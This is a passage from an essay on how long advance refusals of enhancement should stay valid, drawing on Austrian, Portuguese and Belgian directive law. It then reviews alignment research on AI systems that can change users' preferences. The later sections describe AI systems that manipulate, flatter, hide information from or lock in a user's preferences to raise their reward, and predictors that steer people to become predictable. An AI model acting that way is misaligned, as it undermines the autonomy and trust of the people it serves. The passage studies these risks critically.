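|---|---|---|
| Austrian refusal of treatment | Eight years, or less by choice | Another medical consultation |
| Portuguese living will | Five years | The same steps as the first registration |
| French directive | No limit (three years until 2016) | Nothing |
| German directive | No limit | Nothing |
| Belgian euthanasia declaration | No limit if made since 2 April 2020, otherwise five years | Nothing, or a new declaration to replace an old one |

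A lapsed Austrian directive no longer binds doctors, but they must still use it as evidence of what the patient would want. *§ 9 PatVG Berücksichtigung*, reproduced in the legal database JUSLINE, lists factors that give such a document more weight, including how recently and how often the patient renewed it. Suppose Ana signed at thirty, renewed every eight years until she was sixty-two and forgot at seventy. Her lapsed refusal would count for much more than one she had signed at thirty and never renewed.

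Renewing is harder in Portugal. The Portugal Post's *Portugal's Living Will Gap* reports that people must return to a registration counter or post a notarised form, and that the register sends no reminders. At the end of 2025 it held 45,247 living wills, for a population of about ten million. Most Portuguese adults do not know what a living will is, so it would be wrong to blame the five-year limit for the low number. The national ethics council attributed it to this lack of awareness, a laborious procedure and a confusing form.

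Directives can also become outdated where the law sets no limit. Germany relies on the patient's representative to notice this, but a stricter draft published by Stiftung Patientenschutz would have made directives binding only if they were less than two years old and based on expert advice. The Netherlands had no official period of validity in 2018, but DutchNews.nl's *Living wills are often too old to sanction euthanasia* (2018) reports that the euthanasia review body had reprimanded a doctor for relying on a five-year-old declaration. Fewer than half of the Dutch people with a living will kept it up to date, and a fixed term would at least have given people a deadline for renewing theirs.

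The difficulty of renewing may matter as much as the length of the term. Austria has a separate declaration for seriously ill people who want help to end their lives, and it used to lapse after one year. The Constitutional Court struck down that limit in December 2024. Austria's justice minister, Anna Sporrer, later explained that the court had objected to the demanding renewal procedure, not to the limit itself. The bill that followed, the Austrian Parliament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Sterbeverfügungsgesetz geändert wird* (2026), keeps the one-year term but would let a person renew the declaration repeatedly for five years after making it, if one doctor confirms each time that they have capacity, have decided freely and have a qualifying illness.

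### How Belgium dropped its limit

A Belgian euthanasia declaration is a request, unlike Ana's refusal. It allows a doctor to end the life of a patient who has a serious, incurable condition and is irreversibly unconscious. Under the original 2002 act, it counted only if the patient had made or confirmed it less than five years before losing the ability to express her wishes.

The five-year limit had helped the act pass legal review. The Council of State, which advises on bills, explains in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Avis du Conseil d'État* (2020) that it relied partly on the limit in 2001 when it found that the act adequately protected the right to life. The Constitutional Court did the same in 2004.

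To renew a declaration, people had to fill in the form again in front of two witnesses, but they could withdraw it at any time without formalities. Hope reports in *Parliament approves change to euthanasia law* that 7,156 people had to renew in 2019. That figure counts the renewals that were due, so we cannot tell from it how many people missed theirs.

Parliament first tried a compromise in a law of May 2019, which extended the term to ten years and let people who registered their declaration choose a different term or none. Those who registered would get a reminder every ten years, and a declaration without a time limit would stay valid if they did not reply. The scheme never took effect because the government did not issue the decree it needed. Two Green members, Barbara Creemers and Séverine de Laveleye, then proposed removing the limit.

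*Rapport de la première lecture* (Rigot, 2019) records that committee members who supported dropping the renewal requirement called it pointless paperwork, since people could withdraw their declarations anyway. They also argued that many people did not notice when their five years were up, so their declarations were void when they needed them. One member, a doctor with many poor patients, said few of them made a declaration because the procedure was too complicated. Another pointed out that neither wills nor advance refusals of treatment expired. The sponsors added that having to renew made people anxious and deterred some from making a declaration, though the Council of State did not examine whether it had that deterrent effect.

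Opponents worried about people who could no longer withdraw. Catherine Fonck, a Christian democrat, said that memories fade and that people may not think the same way at twenty, forty and seventy. In a later debate, reported in Tillieux's *Rapport complémentaire* (2020), she argued that withdrawing is easy only for people who are well, and that some people prefer a short term because they fear forgetting that they signed anything.

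The Council of State observed that under the bill people would have to act to end a declaration, whereas before they had to act to keep it in force. It accepted that the more time passed after a declaration was made, the more likely the person was to lose capacity before reconsidering it. But it said that a five-year limit did not remove that risk, and that people with a progressive dementia usually have some time to reconsider. It also thought it reasonable to expect people who change their minds to act. The Council concluded that the bill did not disproportionately weaken the protection of life.

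It preferred Fonck's version, in which people could choose a time limit for their own declaration. Those unsure of their future views could then oblige themselves to reconsider. The bill's supporters replied that differing time limits would be complicated to administer and would bring back disputes about lapsed declarations. One supporter thought that people who chose no limit might wrongly believe their decision was final. Parliament rejected the optional limit.

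The bill passed by 95 votes to 3, with 37 abstentions, and became the law of 15 March 2020. The health ministry's leaflet, FOD Volksgezondheid's *Wilsverklaring inzake euthanasie*, explains that declarations from before 2 April 2020 still last only five years from their date. People who had signed one had to make a new declaration to get one without a time limit. Otherwise, the old one would have expired by spring 2025.

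This history only weakly supports an expiry date for Ana's refusal. The Belgian limit made it less likely that a doctor would end someone's life based on an outdated request, and Belgium never applied it to refusals of treatment. Ana's closest equivalent is the advance request in case three, where others would do something irreversible to her because of an old document. Anyone who agrees with Fonck has a stronger reason to put a time limit on requests for enhancement than on refusals of it.

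### What the length of the term changes

A short term catches changes of mind sooner but gives people who have not changed more chances to forget. Some invented figures show how large each effect could be. Suppose 2% of the people who still hold to their refusal change their minds each year, never change back and never revoke unless someone asks them. After *n* years, the share of refusals that are out of date is

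1 − 0.98ⁿ

which gives 9.6% after five years, 14.9% after eight and 55.4% after forty.

Suppose a person who has not changed her mind has a 5% chance of missing each renewal. Over forty years, a five-year term requires seven renewals, not counting the one due on the last day. The chance that she misses at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. An eight-year term requires four renewals, and the chance falls to 19%.

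| Term | Out of date when the term ends | Out of date on an average day | Unwanted lapse within forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.0% | 1.0% | 86% |
| Five years | 9.6% | 4.9% | 30% |
| Eight years | 14.9% | 7.7% | 19% |
| No expiry, over forty years | 55.4% | 31.4% | 0% |

The third column assumes that every renewal removes the refusals people no longer want. A one-year term is hard to defend on these figures, because most steadfast people would lose their refusal at some point. The choice between five and eight years is much closer.

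Reminders could matter more than the length of the term. If they cut the chance of missing each renewal from 5% to 1%, the risk of an unwanted lapse over forty years would be 7% with five-year terms and 4% with eight-year terms. A five-year term with good reminders would then carry less risk of an unwanted lapse than an eight-year term without them, and it would also end an outdated refusal sooner.

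The assumptions probably make both problems look worse than they are. Some people revoke their refusals without being asked. If half of those who changed their minds did so, about 28% of the original signers would still have an unwanted refusal on file after forty years, instead of 55%. Someone who forgets one renewal is also probably more likely to forget the next, which would mean that fewer people ever miss one. The 2% figure is also only a guess.

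### What should happen when a refusal lapses

The harm from an unwanted lapse depends on what the lapse allows others to do. Suppose 100 people reach the end of a five-year term. On the figures above, about ten have changed their minds and let their refusals lapse, and four or five of the other ninety forget to renew. About a third of the lapsed refusals would therefore belong to people who still object to enhancement, and an AI that treated a lapse as consent would enhance them against their will.

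The ten who changed their minds have not agreed to anything either. A woman may stop believing that all enhancement is wrong and still not want an implant in her head. Before Ana signed her refusal, nobody could have enhanced her without asking, and the same should be true after it lapses. If she wants the enhancement, she can say so the next day, but a mistaken enhancement may be permanent.

The Council of State similarly thought that withdrawing a euthanasia declaration should need no formalities, but that any change that widened the possibility of euthanasia should meet the same conditions as a new declaration. Applied to enhancement, this distinction would let a refusal end easily, but consent would always need a full and separate decision.

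A lapse would still change what others may do. While Ana's refusal is in force, a provider should not keep offering her enhancements, and if she loses capacity, nobody may accept one on her behalf. After it lapses, a provider may ask whether she is interested. If she has lost capacity, whoever decides for her should treat the old document as evidence of her wishes, as Austrian doctors do, and may conclude that she would still refuse.

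### Losing capacity before the term ends

An expiry date could do the most harm to people who can no longer renew their directives. Austrian law prevents this by keeping a directive binding for as long as the patient lacks the capacity to renew it (JUSLINE, *§ 7 PatVG Erneuerung*). Belgium's old five-year limit had a similar effect, because it ran only until the patient could no longer express her wishes.

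If Ana renews her refusal at seventy-eight and loses capacity at eighty-one, an Austrian-style rule would keep it binding at eighty-five. If she had let it lapse at seventy-eight, it would only be evidence of her wishes. This seems right, because she was able to renew at seventy-eight, whereas her illness would prevent her from renewing at eighty-six, when the next renewal was due.

Under this rule, however, a woman who develops dementia at sixty and lives to ninety could remain bound by a thirty-year-old refusal, far older than the law would allow for a healthy person. The expiry date cannot help her because she can no longer decide whether to renew. The best time to ask whether she wants to renew the refusal is soon after a diagnosis, while she still has capacity. If she later regained capacity, the Austrian wording suggests that she would again have to renew the refusal or let it lapse.

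### Dates or events

Several events could prompt a review, such as a diagnosis, leaving a church whose teaching was the reason for the refusal, or the arrival of a kind of enhancement that did not exist when the person signed. These reviews happen when there is something new to think about, whereas a fixed date may fall in a year when nothing has changed.

But somebody has to notice the event. An AI that watched Ana's church attendance and medical records to decide when to question her would know far more about her than it needed to. Events can also come too often. An Austrian directive lapses if medicine has changed significantly since the patient made it. If refusals of enhancement lapsed for the same reason, a company could end thousands of them by launching a new product, and people who objected to enhancement on principle would have to renew their refusals every time.

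It would be safer for events to prompt a question about renewal without ending the refusal. Ana could list the events that should count, such as a diagnosis of dementia, and the fixed date would cover any she left out. A renewal prompted by either could restart the term. In Austria, similarly, a patient who changes any part of her directive restarts the eight-year term for all of it.

### When asking becomes pressure

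The more often someone is asked, the more likely she is to say yes at least once without having changed her mind, as could happen in the repeated interviews with seriously ill patients. If someone who still wants to refuse has a 1% chance of saying yes each time, perhaps just to make the questions stop, her chance of ever saying yes is about 4% over four renewals in forty years, and over 99% if a provider asks every month for the same forty years. A single yes after hundreds of refusals is therefore poor evidence that she has changed her mind.

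If Ana says at a review that she no longer wants her refusal, it should end, but as a protection she should not leave with an appointment for the procedure. Another protection is to forbid further questions between reviews unless she raises the subject or one of her listed events occurs. The person who asks should have nothing to gain from the answer, which would exclude companies that sell enhancements. Relatives with strong views of their own should not be in the room.

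A provider that regularly asks people whether they still refuse enhancement should also ask those who requested it in advance whether they still want it. Asking only the refusers pushes everyone towards enhancement. The Belgian debate gives a reason to review advance requests at least as often as refusals.

Renewal can also put pressure on people to keep refusing. A community that opposes enhancement might treat renewal as a public test of loyalty. Keeping renewals private would help, and so would telling only the person concerned when a refusal lapses.

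### The case against any expiry

The best argument against expiry is that a competent person does not need it. Ana can cancel her refusal at sixty with a sentence, so an expiry date would at most prompt her to think about it. A reminder would do the same, but her refusal would stay in force if she forgot to reply. In the example above, 9.6% of refusals were out of date after five years. If four in five of the people who had changed their minds answered a reminder, that would fall to 1.9%. The unused Belgian scheme of 2019 would have used reminders in this way for declarations without a time limit.

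Expiry also leaves the work of renewing to people who have not changed their minds, and those who are ill, poor or disorganised are the most likely to miss a renewal. Someone who refuses enhancement as a matter of faith may find it insulting to have to reapply every few years. Ana worried that other people would wear her down, and people who knew the expiry date would know when to try.

These are good reasons to prefer reminders while a person has capacity, but they are weaker once she has lost it. Suppose Ana signed at thirty, ignored every reminder for fifty years and then developed dementia. With reminders alone, her refusal would still be binding at eighty-five, and in case two it would keep her from a treatment that could restore her mind. Nobody could tell whether she had ignored the reminders because she was certain or because she had stopped caring. If the refusal had expired, her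 carers would still have to take it seriously, but they could also consider her reasons for it, her later life and what she wants now.

An opponent can reply that this is unfair to the woman who was certain all along. She would lose the guarantee that her refusal binds others, and her carers might guess wrongly. That loss is real, and it is the main reason to make renewal as easy as answering a message and to send several reminders before a refusal lapses. She could also ask for a refusal with no expiry date, much as Fonck wanted Belgians to be able to choose their own limit. But the people who choose that option will tend to be those surest they will never change, and Ana at thirty would probably have been one of them.

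## Which self's preferences should an AI be built to serve?

A renewal rule sets when an AI asks Ana whether she still refuses enhancement. But an AI that talks to her every day for eight years may also influence her answer. Most AI training methods don't account for this. They represent a person's preferences as a single reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and train the system to score as highly as possible, as though those preferences would never change.

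*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. One of its examples closely resembles Ana's refusal. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Then she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction may score higher by soothing her worries about health than by nagging her to eat well. Alice would then be content in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

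### A model in which the AI can change the person

Economists have written about welfare under changing tastes since the 1950s, and AI researchers had already studied systems with an incentive to change their users. Carroll and colleagues gave the problem a general formal language, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), on which later work has drawn. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the world is in some state, the AI acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. A DR-MDP has five parts:

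- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the AI takes action a when they are in s and θ.
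- Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives to that step when she is in cognitive state θ.

Because T includes θ′, the AI's actions can change the person as well as the world. Any θ can score any step, so Ana's preferences at thirty can be used to score her seventies, and her preferences at seventy can be used to score her thirties.

A policy is a rule for choosing the AI's actions in every situation. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, so somebody must decide whose scores count. Pettigrew's weighted average combines the scores for a person making her own choice, but here an AI makes the choice and can also affect which self will exist to judge it.

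### Ana over five decades

Some invented figures show how much depends on that decision. Suppose an AI controls Ana's access to enhancement and plans for the five decades from her thirtieth birthday. Her refusing self gives +5 to each decade she lives unenhanced and −10 to each decade she lives enhanced. Her later self gives them −5 and +10. If the AI leaves her alone, she changes her mind at sixty. It has three policies to choose from:

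- **N:** never enhance her, whatever she says.
- **G:** leave her alone and grant her request at sixty.
- **P:** persuade her during the first decade, then enhance her from forty.

Under P, Ana spends the first decade unenhanced, and the self who refuses enhancement still scores that decade. Under N, she still changes her mind at sixty, then lives two more decades without the enhancement she now wants.

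| Who scores the decades | N | G | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her first self scores all five | 25 | −5 | −35 |
| Her last self scores all five | −25 | 5 | 35 |
| Each decade's self scores that decade | 5 | 35 | 45 |

The first self scores G at −5: 15 for the three unenhanced decades and −20 for the two enhanced ones. If each Ana scores only the decades she lives through, the two enhanced decades earn 20 instead, and the total is 35.

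Her first self ranks N highest and her last self ranks P highest, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could pursue in such cases.

| Objective | Whose scores the AI adds up | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Ana as she is at thirty | N |
| Final reward | Ana as she is at the end | P |
| Real-time reward | Ana as she is in each decade | P |
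| Natural shifts reward | Ana as she would have been in each decade if the AI had done nothing | G |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana as she is in each decade, provided the AI does not alter how she changes | G |
| Myopic reward | Ana as she is now, for the present decade only | G or P |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Every self separately, compared with inaction | N |

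### Serving the first Ana

Under initial reward, N scores highest, with 25. Carroll and colleagues show that an AI with this objective can still have strong reasons to interfere with Ana. The objective is attractive because her later opinions don't affect the AI's score, so the AI seems to have no reason to change her.

One danger is preference lock-in, in which an AI keeps serving preferences that a person has dropped, or keeps the person from dropping them. Carroll's group took the idea from discussions of "value lock-in" in whole societies and applied it to one person using one system. N already serves a dropped preference from sixty onwards. Now suppose that at sixty Ana could go to another provider. Refusing her would then achieve nothing, and her first self would score the result at −5, as under G. If the AI instead spent thirty years keeping her opposed to enhancement, her first self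 would score the result at 25. By her first self's scores, the AI would therefore do best by steering her away from enhanced friends and favourable news about enhancement.

A renewal every eight years would not expose this, because Ana would sincerely confirm her refusal each time. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining a system on a user's latest preferences. A user who is locked in may express the old preference again.

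Serving someone's first self can also mean changing him into someone who hates the result. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he is miserable and wants to stop, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. Similarly, if Ana had asked at thirty for an enhancement that made her wretched by fifty, an AI with this objective would keep her enhanced.

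A variant comes closer to the ordinary medical rule. At every step, the AI replans based on the person's current preferences and does not expect them to change. It would leave Ana unenhanced until sixty and then grant her request, as in G. But it would grant the request just as readily if somebody else had manipulated her into making it.

### Serving the last Ana, or each Ana in turn

The case for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight. Ana's last self gives P 35 points, the most of the three. But she would give 50 to a policy of enhancing Ana by force at thirty, and final reward would favor that policy because it ignores what her younger selves thought at the time. Carroll and colleagues therefore call this objective "carte blanche" for influence. They compare it to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it.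 A chatbot can win their approval by being right, but also by flattering them or hiding information.

Real-time reward looks fairer, because each Ana judges the decade she lives through. It gives the AI no reason to enhance her by force, since her refusing self would rate the first decade −10. But persuasion (P) still beats G by ten points, because it replaces two decades that Ana would have rated +5 with two that she rates +10. The AI therefore gains by turning her early into someone who is happier with her life.

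Like Pettigrew's average, this result depends on the two selves using the same scale. If the refusing Ana felt twice as strongly as her scores reflect, they would be +10 and −20, and P and G would tie at 50. The example also assumes that persuasion does no harm. If Ana resented the campaign enough to score her thirties below −5, G would win.

Whether the AI gains by persuading Ana also depends on how far ahead it plans. Over one decade, persuasion gains it nothing, but over two it brings 15 points, compared with 10 for leaving her alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two possible selves, where the effects of the AI's actions are certain and the change is permanent. If the average long-run reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about, because the loss from changing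 the person is temporary and the benefit keeps accumulating.

Maximizing real-time reward can even go against the wishes of every self. Suppose one self rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the other rates them at 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone, but influence turns the first self into the second, who rates both options higher. Over five steps, leaving the person alone earns 25 points, while influencing her until the last step earns 85. An AI might likewise raise Ana's total just by making her easier to please.

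### Letting Ana change by herself

The natural shifts objective scores each decade by the preferences Ana would have had then if the AI had done nothing. Her refusing self therefore scores the first three decades and her later self the last two, whatever the AI does. G gets 35, while N and P get 5 each. Under P, the persuaded Ana enjoys being enhanced in her forties and fifties, but the AI scores those decades by the preferences of the Ana who would still have been refusing.

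Constrained real-time reward gives the same result because it excludes any policy that alters how Ana's preferences develop. That rules out P, and G then scores 35 to N's 5.

G wins under these two objectives regardless of how strongly either self feels. In each decade, it gives the Ana who would naturally have been there what she prefers, so doubling one self's scores would not change the ranking.

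However, both objectives take the path Ana would have followed without the AI as the standard. If advertising would have changed her mind at sixty, that change counts as natural. But under the constrained version, the AI may not give her an honest explanation of a safer method at forty-five if it would change her mind. Taken literally, this version also rules out answering her questions if the answers could sway her. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, doing nothing is the only policy the constrained version favours.

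### Requiring every self to agree

ParetoUD is the group's own cautious proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy passes this test if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

For Ana, inaction means never enhancing her. Her first self gives policy N 25 points, G −5 and P −35, so G and P fail and only N remains.

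The rule is more useful where the selves partly agree. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each possible future Taylor prefers her own career, but all of them think staying stuck would be worst, so the AI may encourage either career. Similarly, Ana's refusing self and her later self might both prefer a cure for dementia to staying ill, and the rule would then allow a cure that did not enhance her. The rule doesn't require comparing how strongly different selves feel. It also extends Pettigrew's proposed test for nudges, which is that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

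Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule is very conservative. In Ana's case it is also arbitrary, because the result depends on which policy we count as inaction. Her two selves have opposite preferences, so any change that suits one is worse for the other. If the default were to grant competent requests, as in medicine, G would be the baseline. N would then fail because her last self prefers G, and P would fail because her first self does. Whichever of the three policies is the default, only that one passes. The rule therefore protects the status quo whether or not it deserves protection. Although the rule is meant to protect every self, with N as the default it would let an AI refuse a competent woman of sixty for the rest of her life.

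### Looking one step ahead, or choosing one self

A myopic AI considers only the present step. When Ana is thirty, leaving her alone and persuading her both earn 5 points, so it has no reason to prefer either. If persuasion slightly annoys her, it leaves her alone and grants her request at sixty. If she enjoys the conversations, it persuades her without planning to.

Shortening an AI's planning horizon can therefore prevent influence that is rewarded only after years, but not influence that pleases people straight away. For example, a recommender system that optimizes only for the next click will serve clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it because users lose trust.

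It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will come to behave like one that plans ahead.

Under privileged reward, the designers avoid the conflict by choosing one self in advance. If they choose Ana's refusing self, the AI follows N, and if they choose her later self, it follows P. They could instead choose an ideal Ana who is calm, impartial and fully informed, as some philosophers have proposed. But nobody can become that Ana or ask her anything, so the designers would have to guess what she wants. This objective works well only if the designers already know which self is right.

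### The same numbers with a different story

Two more examples suggest why no formula is likely to settle the matter. In one, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories and turn him into a believer. Bob now scores a step at 10 if the AI leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him the theories. As a believer, he would score being left alone at −100 and being shown the theories at 100. Under real-time reward, the AI converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because two later steps at 100 outweigh the first at −100.

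In the other, Diana is lying tired on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once energised she would be glad of the nudges. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike.

P can be read in the same two ways. The AI might persuade Ana by flattering her and hiding the risks, or it might tell her the truth after she grew up in a closed community that lied to her about enhancement. The totals are the same either way, so the reason for allowing or forbidding the persuasion has to come from outside the model.

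People also have preferences about how their preferences should change. When Ana wrote "even if I later ask", she was rejecting a future change of mind as well as an enhancement. The model can represent such a preference only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the changes themselves. That would record Ana's objection more accurately, but her later self might score the same change as an improvement.

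### An assistant's duties

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI should not aim to satisfy preferences in the first place. On its account, preferences come from a person's values and reasons, and an AI that looks only at the preferences cannot tell whether those reasons are good.

Some changes of preference are easy to deal with because the person has learned something. If Ana refused enhancement because she wrongly believed that it caused seizures, the AI could aim at what she would want if she knew the facts. But if she knew all the facts at both ages and came to care about different things, neither self is better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that averaging her selves' preferences would help. Besides the familiar problem of how to weight each self, they object that averaging ignores the practical unity of a person's life.

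They would instead hold each AI to standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone affected. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. It accepts that some options cannot be ranked, and helps the person make an informed choice without deciding which is best. It lets their values change without manipulating or restricting them.

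When Ana is sixty, this ideal favours G. N would restrict her, and P would be wrong if it involved manipulation. The ideal also improves on the constrained objective, because a good assistant can answer Ana's questions honestly even if the answers change her mind. But it is vague about the hardest part of Ana's case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. Someone could use this against Ana by calling her conviction at thirty a value and her request at sixty a mere preference.

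An AI that earns reward by carrying out the user's current instructions has an incentive to get instructions that are easier to carry out. In a more technical part of their paper, they suggest building AI systems that compare outcomes only when the instructions come in the same order and at the same times. In Ana's case, such an AI would compare N with G, because in both she refuses until sixty and then asks. It would not rank G against P, because in P she asks at forty. It would therefore have no reason to hurry her request or prevent it, which is what we should want from an AI that looks after a refusal she is free to revoke. They say it is still unclear how to build such a system at scale.

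### Changes of mind and noise

The example gives the AI each Ana's exact preferences, but a real system would have to infer them from what she says and does. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how steady such evidence is by asking people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many children depended on them.

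The main analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five planned sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order each time. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers least when nearly everything favoured one patient, and more often when some considerations favoured one patient and some the other.

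The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew. The researchers then trained AI models to predict individual choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were relatively unsteady in both their answers and their fitted models than for the 147 who were relatively steady in both. When the researchers trained one model on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model predicted every group less accurately.

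Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because no fixed model can correctly predict two opposite answers to the same question. But predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse as people answered more questions after the training session. Random slips at a constant rate would not produce that pattern, so some people's way of deciding was probably changing.

It is much harder to say whether an AI should follow the change. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons. An AI that watched Ana's choices but never asked about them would have the same difficulty.

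The sessions took place over about two weeks and concerned strangers' kidneys, so we can learn little from the study about how often a conviction like Ana's changes over thirty years. It does suggest that an AI could mistake an ordinary fluctuation in someone's preferences for a new self, particularly when a decision involves considerations that are hard to weigh against each other.

### Limits on how far an AI may change someone

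Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on the DR-MDP. They think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They add the person's beliefs to the model as a separate part, along with the way the system presents information and options. The AI then tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

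- **Inner coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person she is at the end should not reject too much of what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** it may change her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
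- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Epistemic integrity separates persuading Ana with lies from telling her the truth, which the scores in her example cannot do. Empowerment supports waiting before an irreversible enhancement. Inner coherence is more doubtful, because someone reconsidering a deep conviction will often feel torn, and an AI told to keep inner conflict low might talk her out of thinking about it.

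Reflective endorsement and bounded influence conflict in Ana's case, and which policies are acceptable depends on how strict each requirement is. Suppose we measure her last self's dissatisfaction by how far a policy falls short of her favourite, P. The shortfall is 30 points for G and 60 for N. Suppose also that P uses two units of influence, one for each of the two decades in which Ana would otherwise still have been refusing. If the limits are 40 points of dissatisfaction and one unit of influence, only G is acceptable. If designers lower the dissatisfaction limit to 20 points, no policy is acceptable. If they then raise the influence limit to two units, only P is acceptable.

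Kanwal and Tran leave these limits open and say that setting them involves moral choices as well as facts. They present the framework as a sketch and do not test it on people. They also criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often, and say this happens because inaction leaves reward unchanged. A more accurate explanation is that the rule compares inaction with itself, so inaction always passes. Reward can change without the AI acting, because people in the original model can change their minds while the AI does nothing, as Ana does.

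Their own limit on influence also needs a baseline. They suggest that this might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and they accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. If Ana refused enhancement because her community punished anyone who asked about it, an AI that stayed close to a no-intervention baseline would help keep her from asking.

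## How should an AI respond when someone revokes an old refusal?

An AI that controls access to enhancement will eventually face a case like Ana's, whatever objective its designers choose. Ana refused enhancement thirty years ago, and her refusal is on file. Now sixty, she writes, "I've changed my mind. I'd like the enhancement." If she is competent and has reconsidered, her old refusal no longer applies. But the same words could come from a woman whose employer is pressuring her, who is becoming ill, or who has spent months talking to an AI that favours enhancement.

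### Tests for a real change of mind

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are good. Ammann's main test is self-determination, meaning how actively the person took part in the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

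Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. A man who finds it boring suspects he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he loves it. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and comes to love it after the cult uses drugs and psychological techniques on her. The man could have given up at any point, but the woman had largely lost that ability. A third person comes to love jazz because a recommendation system keeps showing them videos about it. Ammann finds this case unclear because the viewer could probably have stopped watching but never set out to like jazz.

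The test works best when somebody else controls the process. It is too strict about changes that nobody controls. Suppose Ana comes to want enhancement after nursing her mother through dementia. She did not choose that experience and could hardly have stopped it from affecting her, yet few people would call her new view illegitimate. The test is also too lenient about a series of small, freely chosen steps. If Ana takes mild enhancements one at a time, she can stop after each, but each may leave her less inclined to stop.

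The test also has to apply to the earlier refusal. If Ana signed her refusal at thirty in a community that punished anyone who asked about enhancement, it fails the test too. An AI that examined only the later wish would favour the earlier one just because it came first.

Another test is to ask Ana for her reasons, as Standing and Lawlor would with a psychiatric patient who wants to cancel a directive. But some people express good reasons badly, and someone in the early stages of mania may argue fluently. An AI that helps Ana put her reasons into words may end up supplying them.

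Waiting to see whether the wish lasts is a good check on passing influences, such as a sales campaign or a bad month at work, but a poor one on lasting influences, because a cult member may be just as keen a year later. Checking her factual beliefs would expose lies she had been told, but not a one-sided selection of true facts like the one in the German films about dementia.

These tests are more useful for finding specific problems, such as an employer's deadline, a false belief or a manic episode, than for proving that a change is genuine. Someone can address problems like these. If a reasonable search finds none, the AI should accept that Ana has changed her mind. Demanding proof would hold her to a standard that hardly any decision could meet, including the one she made at thirty.

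The questions can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering. For example, a medical treatment is more popular when researchers describe it by survival rates than by death rates. People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. Making Ana defend her request straight away might strengthen a wish she was only trying out. It would be safer to begin with an open question whose wording someone outside the provider has approved.

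### When the AI may have caused the change

An AI that has talked to Ana every day for years has more evidence than anyone about how she changed her mind. But it is badly placed to judge the change, because it chose much of what she read about enhancement and may have caused the wish it is now assessing.

This can happen without anyone intending it. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes how prediction alone can cause it. A system with enough influence over people can become more accurate by steering them towards the outcomes it predicts. An AI rewarded for predicting Ana's wishes could succeed by understanding her or by making her more predictable. She might be easiest to predict if she never changed her mind, so there is a risk that the AI will discourage her from doing so, as well as a risk that it will push her towards enhancement.

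This influence is hard to detect in a single case but easier to detect across many users. Suppose 6% of one AI's users revoke their refusals each year, compared with 2% of similar people who don't use it. If the groups are otherwise alike, about two-thirds of the users' revocations would not have happened that year without the AI. That wouldn't show whether Ana's was one of them, and the extra revocations might come from honest answers to people's questions. But it would give an outside auditor a good reason to read the conversations.

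### OpenAI's rules for conflicting instructions

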